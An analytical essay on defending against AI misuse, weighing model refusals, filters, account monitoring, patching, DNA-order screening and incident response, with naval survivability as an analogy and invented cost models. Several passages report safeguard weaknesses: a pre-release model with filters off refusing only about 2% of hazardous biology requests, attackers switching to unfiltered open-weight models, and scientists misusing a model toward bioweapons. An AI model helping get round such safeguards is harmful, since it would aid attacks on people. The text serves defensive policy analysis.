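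The PHP security team published 15 flaws between July and mid-October and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). The team therefore closed about seven such reports for every flaw it published, and a false report takes as long to rule out as a real one takes to confirm. It still had a backlog. If a team can handle 30 reports a month and already receives 40, a tool that doubles the number of reports adds another 40 to the queue each month without producing any more fixes. The ships in Hughes's salvo equation had the same problem once an attack contained more missiles than they could shoot down.

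AI can help with the checking too. PHP's team uses a restricted OpenAI model, Daybreak Red, to test whether a reported attack works and to group reports that have the same cause. People still decide every case and write or review every patch. If maintainers trust models with more of that work, the rate of repair could rise quickly, but a bad fix to software used on most of the world's websites could do great damage.

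### Flaws that stay open

Haste has already produced at least one incomplete repair. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which came from an incomplete October fix. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a further flaw that reopened the same route of attack. Operators who had rushed to update in October had to do it again, and some will tire of repeated urgent updates.

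Attackers can run the same searches as defenders. Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz all reported the memory-limit problem within two weeks, so a criminal group with similar tools could plausibly have found it that month too. That makes 90 days of secrecy look long. But publishing sooner would put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind, and would expose users who are slow to install updates to a published flaw even earlier.

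Every published fix helps attackers find the weakness in machines that lack it. Slow installers are therefore also worse off than an old ship in a modern fleet, because strengthening one frigate does not show the enemy how to sink the others. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP in October. The official fixes covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5, while the flaws reportedly go back to version 5. Someone with an older version has to upgrade, which may break the website, or find a supplier who has adapted the fix. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the servers still vulnerable.

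Some software has no maintainer left to write a fix. Sanabria notes that PHP also runs inside 12-year-old home routers, storage devices and company appliances, and many of their owners probably don't know it is there. He considers these low risk if they are not exposed to untrusted networks. An owner who can't get a patch can disconnect the device from the internet, replace it, or put it on a separate part of the network where a break-in would do less harm.

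## Biological misuse: when recovery may come too late

A pandemic that someone started with help from an AI model is the hardest case for a defence that relies on recovery. People can't stay apart for long, whereas the owner of a router that has no patch can disconnect it. A contagious disease can spread from the first few patients to much of the world, and deaths can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

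### Esvelt's plan

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a plan for preventing and surviving deliberate pandemics, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt warned that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might be able to start one alone. His argument rests on biotechnology getting cheaper and would hold without AI, although AI could increase the number of people able to do this.

Delay means keeping dangerous knowledge and materials from people who would misuse them. Esvelt proposed a treaty against experiments that identify viruses capable of causing pandemics, and an agreement among journals not to publish such work. Laboratories would have to insure themselves against causing a catastrophe. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen every order, and he estimated that this screening could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

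To detect an outbreak, laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and aircraft (metagenomic sequencing) and look for any sequences growing exponentially. They would not need to know in advance what they were looking for, so they could detect a new virus, even one that spread widely before anyone felt ill.

For Esvelt, defence mostly meant preventing infection. He wanted comfortable, reliable respirators for the people who supply food, water, power, policing and health care, about a tenth of the American population by his estimate. He also wanted stockpiles of vital parts, rapid tests, and ventilation and germicidal light to clean indoor air. He supported vaccines but would not rely on them, because a capable attacker might choose or alter a virus to evade them.

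Esvelt kept delay in the plan because most of these defences did not yet exist. Threats of punishment also have little effect on someone who wants mass death, unless that person expects every available attack to fail. Until defences are strong enough to create that expectation, denying access is the only protection. Esvelt claimed that the delaying policies would cost governments nothing, which seems optimistic, since someone has to pay for inspections, screening and insurance.

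### The arithmetic of late detection

If infections double every d days, then:

infections on day t = infections at the start × 2^(t/d)

The table gives the growth since the first day for two doubling times.

| Day | Doubling every four days | Doubling every eight days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 times | 6 times |
| 40 | about 1,000 times | 32 times |
| 100 | about 34 million times | about 5,800 times |

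Suppose an outbreak starts with ten infections and doubles every four days. If health officials notice it at 10,000 infections, that will be on about day 40. With surveillance twice as sensitive, they would notice it at 5,000 infections, only four days earlier. Doubling the number of hospital beds would also keep them from filling up for about four more days.

Slowing the spread achieves much more. If cleaner air and fewer contacts lengthen the doubling time from four days to eight, there are 32 times fewer infections on day 40, and the gap keeps widening. Even if such measures never stopped the disease, they would leave more people uninfected when a vaccine arrived.

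The simple model leaves out several factors. Growth slows as people become immune or change their behaviour, so the figure of 34 million cannot apply to a large outbreak. At that rate, 300 initial infections would become 10 billion, more than the world's population. Chance matters early on, when an outbreak may die out or one crowded event may speed it up. Symptoms take time to appear and laboratories take time to report, so officials receive counts that are already out of date. The model also counts infections rather than deaths and doesn't include response times.

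Real outbreaks can still spread too quickly for a fast response to contain. Governments had set a goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. Esvelt points out that 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus in November 2021, it had infected about a quarter of Americans. Even once a vaccine exists, health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time, whereas PHP's maintainers could offer a fix to every website on the day they released it.

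### How much a model helps a novice

The best public experiment on this question found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling steps in virus research. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading AI models with the safety filters off, and 76 to have only the ordinary internet. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks.

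The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. People with models did better on most of the individual tasks and usually got further before they stopped. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice about planning. The trial therefore does not establish that laboratory work needs practical skill that no chatbot can supply. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the planning mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. The trial also provides little evidence about the trained biologists who worried Esvelt most.

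### Safeguards on biology questions

Developers have already decided that the risk justifies strict filters. At first, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 diverted almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests suggested the stronger model could give malicious users help they could not get elsewhere. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85%, mainly for questions about health and education. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

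This makes the best public model of little use to many people who develop vaccines and drugs, so prevention slows part of the defence, as the filters slowed Hugging Face's staff. Anthropic's remedy is again verified access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model under a different name. Vetting suits biology better than emergency computer repair, because a vaccine researcher can usually wait a few days for approval.

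Outside testers have found weaknesses that developers missed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for three weeks before its release in November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its biology filters switched off scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6% for human experts. This score measures the model's knowledge, not what an ordinary user could get from it. The same version refused only about 2% of one set of hazardous requests, while earlier models tested in this way had refused them all.

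Versions with the full safeguards blocked all of these requests, so the fault would have mattered only if someone got past the filters. OpenAI corrected it about a week after SecureBio reported it. The episode is a good reason to test each layer separately, since a working filter can hide a fault in the model's refusals.

Testing once before release may not be enough either. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same question on different days. SecureBio now repeats its tests on models from ten developers. It checks both whether they refuse dangerous questions and whether they answer harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

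The tests behind developers' own risk judgements have also drawn criticism. MCNAIR's outside critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training towards known chemical or biological weapons. The company's assessment therefore depends on whether a model could replace or greatly speed up experts. The critique calls for new tests, more trials with people and independent assessments. The gap between the models' test results and the novices' performance in 2025 suggests that multiple-choice scores are a poor substitute for these.

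Account monitoring is another layer of defence. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development. The case suggests that misuse can come from experts as well as novices. If the scientists had done the same work on a downloaded model, the main protection would have been filtered training data.

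### Screening DNA orders

A user who gets advice from a model still needs physical materials. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-science research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027 and does not cover private buyers. A later administration could also change it.

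Esvelt welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder, but he wanted suppliers to screen all their customers, according to a report from the journal Science relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers.

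The screening software seems fairly good. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a test of four programs against sequences that AI had redesigned. Two were robust, and upgrades improved the others. Getting everyone to use such software well may be harder. Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to pass realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even then, an attacker might find a supplier that doesn't screen or whose screening fails.

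The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They have an interest in sharing the burden of prevention with another industry, but they are probably right about the value of screening, because it works whether an attacker got advice from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

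Governments are also acting on the research itself. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, saying that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". This position is close to Esvelt's argument for delay, but a national policy falls well short of the treaty Esvelt proposed.

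### After an outbreak begins

Detection and defence look less advanced. By 2025 American health officials were testing aircraft wastewater at some airports, but mainly for known viruses. This can show how far a known disease has spread but might miss a new one. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that untargeted sequencing at every American port of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) called the country's biosecurity governance "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats".

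Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air must be prepared years ahead, like a ship's bulkheads. The respirators Esvelt wanted did not exist in 2022, and he estimated that stockpiling them would cost less than $300 per essential worker. The kind of germicidal light he favoured clearly killed microbes, but nobody had yet shown how much it reduced the spread of disease among people. He also called for more safety studies before anyone installed it widely at high intensity.

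Vaccine development has become much faster, but not fast enough. In 2020 regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 about 11 months after the virus was sequenced, although mRNA technology lets developers design a candidate within days. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Other countries and companies continued their work, but the decision reduced American investment in one of the quickest available responses.

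AI may help with some of the recovery. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contribution to solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. A model might design a vaccine sooner, but people would still need time to test, manufacture and distribute it.

### Prevention or general defences

Some people think protection against biological misuse must rely mainly on prevention, because a pandemic spreads to people who had no part in the decision and its deaths are permanent. Anthropic reasoned this way when it accepted mistakenly diverting thousands of requests to avoid one catastrophic answer. A missed attack could kill millions, which is far worse than the afternoon a researcher loses to a false alarm.

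Others would spend more on defences that also work against natural disease. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University regards DNA screening as necessary but wants more resources for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. Esvelt makes a similar case for clean indoor air. He cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017. Preventing a tenth of that with cleaner air would save $30 billion a year, even if nobody misused a model.

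The choice depends partly on how much worse a deliberate pandemic would be than a natural one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a natural pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year and a deliberate one 0.5%. One programme halves the chance of a deliberate pandemic, and another, at the same price, reduces the harm from either kind by a fifth. In the table, the harm of one natural pandemic is 100 units.

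| Harm from a deliberate pandemic | Expected harm avoided each year by prevention | Expected harm avoided each year by general defences |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a natural one | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ten times as great | 2.5 | 1.4 |

With these figures, prevention becomes the better choice once a deliberate pandemic is about 2.7 times as harmful as a natural one. Esvelt has reason to expect a large difference, because an attacker could release a disease in several places at once and choose one that resists existing vaccines. The possibility of vaccine resistance also weakens the case for relying on medical defences, though clean air and respirators would still work. But nobody knows the real probabilities, and the harm from natural pandemics, which occur every few decades, is much better established than the harm from AI misuse.

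An AI developer can't ventilate a country's schools, but a government can pay for both programmes. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers prevention, detection, response and resilience in one plan, along with attribution, which means finding out who was responsible.

### When recovery can take prevention's place

Recovery can replace prevention only where the harm is bounded, someone notices it early and people can repair it. A ransomware attack on a hospital with separate networks and tested backups may meet all three conditions, if patients can get care in the meantime. The Hugging Face intrusion met them only in part, because the company noticed it late and could not repair all of the harm.

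A pandemic is likely to fail all three. Better defences can change that somewhat, because sequencing wastewater would give earlier warning, and clean air and respirators would limit the spread. These defences are worth funding, but not by weakening biological safeguards or DNA screening, since even an excellent response begins after some people have caught the disease.

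## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A fixed barrier protects less once attackers can go round it, even if it is as strong as ever. Battleship armour still kept out shells in 1944, but aircraft could attack with torpedoes that struck below the armour belt. Similarly, a hosted model that refuses every harmful request gives no protection against someone who has downloaded a different model.

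Interception can also be overwhelmed. The ships in Hughes's salvo equation can stop only so many missiles at once, and the people who review suspicious accounts can handle only so many cases. Repair needs practice in both fields, whether it depends on fire pumps or computer backups.

The rows of the provisional mapping hold up unevenly.

| Defence against AI misuse | Naval counterpart | How well the pairing holds |
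|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Armour | Poorly: it limits who can get help with an attack, and users of open-weight models can remove it |
| Input and output filters | Point defence | Partly: they stop single attempts, but guard no particular target |
| Account monitoring | Sensors | Partly: warnings have tended to come after the first harm |
| Patching of targets | Reduced vulnerability | Well, except that a published patch shows attackers how to attack unpatched machines |
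| Incident response | Damage control | Well, though the responders work for many organisations |

### Closer to an embargo than to armour

The closest naval counterpart to a model's safeguards is probably an arms embargo, because the safeguards belong to the maker of a tool that the attacker wants to use, whereas armour and Phalanx guns belong to the ship under attack. When Argentina invaded the Falklands in April 1982, France stopped delivering air-launched Exocets, leaving the Argentine navy with the five it already had. It fired two of them at Sheffield, so the embargo came too late for that ship, but the rest of the order would have made the war much more dangerous for the British. In June the Argentines mounted Exocets built for warships on a launcher ashore and hit the destroyer HMS Glamorgan. Similarly, someone refused by a hosted model can turn to an open-weight one.

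This limits what the end of naval armour can teach about AI refusals. Navies gave up thick plate because it no longer protected a ship well enough for its weight. Nobody concluded that enemies should be free to buy missiles, which would be the closer parallel to weakening refusals. The better argument for devoting fewer resources to refusals is that many suppliers now offer dangerous capabilities, and that argument doesn't depend on the naval comparison.

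Software defences are also easy to copy. A shipyard had to fit steel to each ship, whereas PHP's maintainers wrote one fix for every website that used PHP. But each organisation has to install the fix, test its own backups and train its staff. Recovery requires a lot of this local work, so it benefits less from easy copying than filters do.

### Who pays and who is harmed

A navy pays for armour and training and loses its own ship if the armour or crew fails, whereas an AI developer pays for refusals and filters but most of the damage from misuse falls on other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better filter costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of damage, including $4 million that the developer would have borne in lost sales and legal costs. Building the filter would leave society as a whole $40 million better off but the developer $6 million worse off.

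Mengesha (2026) similarly argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on testing models and restricting their use, and neglect the ability to coordinate a response when prevention fails. Mengesha thinks this happens because whoever invests in a more robust system bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefits. This probably explains some of the neglect, but filters have the same problem, so it doesn't show whether response or filtering is more underfunded.

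A ship's crew also answers to one captain. The Stark's captain could stop the engines to get a pump working, but nobody was in charge of both OpenAI and Hugging Face during the intrusion of July 2026. Mengesha proposes borrowing advance commitments, shared procedures and permanent bodies for coordinating organisations from nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness.

Someone would have to fund all this. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed money to "societal resilience in the age of AI". Such gifts move money from people who profit from AI towards people it might harm, but the giver decides how much to give and for what. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that governments should treat resilience as a core part of competing in AI. That argument may persuade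 officials who would not fund resilience as a safety measure.

Potential victims are also increasing their own exposure. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than operators can guard against the risks. If a power company chooses badly, its customers lose their electricity without having had a say in the decision.

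### How computing borrowed survivability

Computer security borrowed the idea of survivability almost thirty years ago. In *Report to the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Ellis, Fisher and colleagues (1997) advised the American government on the dangers of depending on an Internet that nobody controlled. They worked at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute later developed what it called survivable network systems, on the assumption that some intrusions would succeed.

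The Software Engineering Institute defined survivability as a system's ability to fulfil its mission in time despite intrusions, failures or accidents. To do this, a system must resist attacks, recognise their effects and recover its services. Naval survivability is divided into susceptibility, vulnerability and recoverability, with no separate category for recognition, probably because a ship's crew can hardly miss an explosion. Computer defenders need that category because intrusions can go unnoticed, as the one at Hugging Face seems to have done for two days.

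The institute turned these ideas into a method called Survivable Network Analysis. Analysts list the services that must keep running and trace the components each one uses. They then work through plausible attacks and trace the components an intruder could reach. Any component that appears in both traces is a weak spot, and for each one the analysts record how the system resists, recognises and recovers from an attack, and what to improve. The Software Engineering Institute (1998) applied the method to a system called Sentinel and proposed changes to its design.

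*Security's goal is to protect the mission, expert says* (Menke, 2000) quotes the security expert Rich Pethia as saying that the "fortress approach is no longer feasible or adequate". He compared the security of the time to a cookie with a hard crust and a soft centre. He said that a system's services should decline gradually under attack instead of failing suddenly, and that the mission mattered more than any component.

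Military engineers took up the idea. *Relationships Between Cyber Resiliency Constructs and Cyber Survivability Attributes* (Bodeau, Graubart and Laderman, 2019) describes a three-part Pentagon requirement for weapon systems: prevent, mitigate and recover. All three parts are mandatory, and designers have to turn them into requirements that testers can measure. NIST, the American standards institute, publishes guidance on building "survivable, trustworthy secure systems". *Cyber Resiliency and Survivability in Aerospace & Defense Domains* (Lala, 2023) divides the field's history into four generations: protection, detection, tolerance of attacks, and regeneration. Each later generation began when engineers accepted that the previous one's defences would sometimes fail, and they added new defences to the old ones.

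Results outside the military look much weaker. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. Part of the rise may come from a larger share of espionage cases, where intruders try hard to stay hidden. Mandiant also found criminals practising "recovery denial". Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) explains that ransomware gangs increasingly attack backups and the systems that manage logins and virtual machines. When intruders pass their access to a second gang, the median time before the handover has fallen from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds.

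Better recovery gives attackers a reason to attack the means of recovery. A government that pays for hospital backups should also pay to keep them where an intruder on the hospital's network cannot reach them.

### A model for the next unit of spending

A simple model illustrates how the balance between prevention and response depends on where attackers get their AI models. Its figures are invented, and it does not come from any of the works cited.

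loss = N × q × (1 − d × r) × H

Here N is the number of misuse attempts, q is the share that get past prevention, d is the chance that someone detects an attack in time to act, and r is the share of the harm that the response then averts. H is the harm an attempt does if it gets through and nobody responds.

Suppose filters on hosted models let through 5% of attempts, while open-weight models let through everything. If 90% of attempts use hosted models, then:

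q = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

Suppose also that detection and response together avert half the harm, so d × r is 0.5. One programme would halve the filters' failure rate, from 5% to 2.5%. Another would raise d × r to 0.75, which halves the harm that remains. The table shows the loss from 1,000 attempts, with H equal to one unit.

| Attempts on hosted models | Loss now | With better filters | With better detection and response |
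|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 72.5 | 61.3 | 36.3 |
| 50% | 262.5 | 256.3 | 131.3 |

If every attacker used a hosted model, the two programmes would be equally good. Better filters cut the loss by only about 16% when 90% of attempts use hosted models, and by about 2% when 50% do, because most of the loss then comes from models the filters don't cover. Better detection and response halve the loss in every row.

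These figures don't support removing the existing filters, because doing so would raise the loss in the 90% case from 72.5 to 500.

Raising d × r to 0.75 would also be hard. If d and r are equal, each has to rise from about 71% to about 87%. The programme achieves almost nothing when r is near zero. For example, if a pandemic response could avert only 5% of the harm, raising the chance of timely detection from 50% to 100% would reduce the loss by less than 3%.

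Patching targets and screening DNA orders are forms of prevention, so they lower q in the model. Unlike filters, they work wherever the AI model runs. If they stopped half of the attempts that now get through, they would halve the loss in every row, even for harm that nobody could repair. When deciding what to fund next, whether a defence depends on the AI model's provider may matter more than whether it prevents or repairs harm.

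### Costs, the lag and attackers who switch

The model does not include the cost of each programme. In the 90% case, better detection and response prevent about 3.2 times as much loss as better filters, and in the 50% case 21 times as much. Filters would still be better value if they cost less than about a third as much as detection and response in the first case, or less than a twenty-first as much in the second.

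They might well be that cheap. Suppose a developer can improve its filters for $10 million, while better detection and response cost $50,000 at each of 6,000 hospitals, or $300 million in all. The filters then cost a thirtieth as much and are the better purchase in both cases. But the hospitals' spending would also protect them against criminals who use no AI, and the model doesn't include that benefit.

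The model also treats hosted and open-weight models as equally dangerous, although the open ones lag several months behind the hosted ones. If an attempt that got past a hosted model's filters did ten times as much harm as one using an open model, better filters would cut the loss by about 41% in the 90% case and 17% in the 50% case. A factor of ten is probably too high for an ordinary lag of three to seven months, but it could be about right just after a hosted model makes a large jump in ability.

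Stricter filters may also lead attackers to switch from hosted to open-weight models. In the 90% case, with equally dangerous models, the benefit of halving the filters' failures would disappear if just 2.3% of all attempts moved. Some attackers would give up instead, since a large open model needs expensive hardware. A provider that tracks only how many requests it blocks can't tell whether the attackers gave up or went elsewhere.

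### The case for adaptation and resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes harm as a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm and then wider effects. Refusals and filters act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the later ones through avoidance, defence and remedy.

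The paper's example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can avoid some attempts by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training them to recognise such emails and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep misleading documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them. Only the remedy resembles damage control, and much of adaptation is prevention carried out by the target.

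The main argument for adaptation, which also underlies Toner's case against permanent non-proliferation, is that a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. The computing needed to train GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, a company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* still recommends that developers release their strongest models in stages, to give society time to adapt. It also says that adaptation can be slow. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the danger. The paper cites an estimate that 27% of spending on climate change goes to adaptation, but that doesn't show what the share should be for AI. It also makes no claims about how well its example measures would work.

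Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and write that it "must become central". They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence besides alignment and attempts to stop models from spreading.

Kapoor and colleagues also think that the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the technology itself does. This could slow attackers, who still have to find accomplices and collect ransoms. But it would also slow hospitals and software maintainers, as suggested by the two years PHP's maintainers took to fix a known problem. The argument holds only if defenders change faster than attackers, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Kapoor and colleagues do say that institutions need serious reform, so they aren't relying on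 today's defences.

Some critics reject the premise that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, which Narayanan and Kapoor set out in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks AI might change human life more than any previous technology. If so, the time societies took to adapt to electricity or cars is a poor guide to how long they will have to adapt to AI.

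### The case for prevention

A model's refusal protects those who have no defences of their own, such as a small hospital without security staff. It also spares them the disruption of an attack, which can force a hospital to cancel operations even if it later restores every file. Current resilience efforts, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "uneven and largely untested", can do little about irreversible harm.

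Prevention also makes response easier. If a regional team can handle 100 serious break-ins a month and 145 occur, 45 victims have to wait. The team's ability to limit the harm therefore depends partly on how many break-ins the filters prevent. The model doesn't include this effect because it keeps d and r fixed.

Non-proliferation is a stronger form of prevention, since it tries to keep the most capable models away from adversaries. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) describes how the company disabled both models for every customer within hours. The shutdown also left American defenders without the models until they returned on 1 July. A government can therefore stop the use of a hosted model quickly, but it could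 not recall an open-weight model with such an order.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defence has to change because attackers can run open-weight models without safeguards. This argument is convincing for many cyberattacks but less so for biology, where O'Brien and colleagues had some success keeping dangerous knowledge out of open models, and where an attacker also needs materials that suppliers can refuse to sell.

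### Safety measures that only postpone failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures can make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. They argue that giving it to her would be wrong, because she would then die falling from much higher instead of breaking a few bones.

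The same reasoning applies to AI if a serious failure is certain, failures do more damage as systems become more powerful, and safety measures delay the first failure until systems are more powerful. A failure here means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, whether through misuse or another cause.

The last of these assumptions is partly true. Anthropic is holding back new models until its misuse classifiers improve, so better classifiers will lead directly to the release of stronger models. But other companies, including developers of open-weight models, are unlikely to wait, so denying one company better classifiers would do little to keep AI from becoming more powerful.

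A second difficulty is that the argument compares only first failures. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this objection, using the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly. They reply that with AI, a small early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a larger one. Early failures do sometimes have that effect, as the loss of Sheffield did for the Royal Navy. But most misuse consists of many separate attacks, so the total harm matters more than the size of the first failure. Smaller incidents also already happen with safeguards in place, so nobody has to weaken a filter to get a warning.

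Even if the argument is right, it gives little reason to rely on recovery instead. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures that limit damage, such as developing an antiviral drug, but they think the largest disasters are harder to undo than to prevent. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing in a rock, but cancelling them would take extremely precise movements. Restoring a computer from a clean copy, as Hugging Face's team did, is a partial exception, because it doesn't require tracing and reversing everything the intruder did.

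### Layers that fail together

The formula for loss, like defence in depth, depends on prevention and response failing for different reasons. But the attacks that get past a good filter are likely to be the skilful ones, which are also the hardest to detect.

Suppose 100 attacks get through the filter, and each would do one unit of harm if nobody responded. Eighty are clumsy, and responders avert 90% of the harm from those. The other 20 are skilful, and responders avert only 10%. The loss is 8 + 18 = 26 units. A better filter stops half of the clumsy attacks and none of the skilful ones. The model would predict a 40% lower loss, since 40% fewer attacks get through. The loss actually falls by only 15%, to 22 units, because responders were already averting most of the harm from the attacks that the better filter stops.

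Layers can also share a weakness. If the same administrator's password opens a hospital's network and its backups, an intruder who steals it can defeat both prevention and recovery. One layer can also disable another, as when hosted models' filters blocked requests from Hugging Face's responders.

More layers may not help against a very capable attacker. A group that can find new flaws in most commercial software might get past five ordinary security products almost as easily as one. A hospital with those five would probably do better to buy a backup that nobody can reach from its network than a sixth product.
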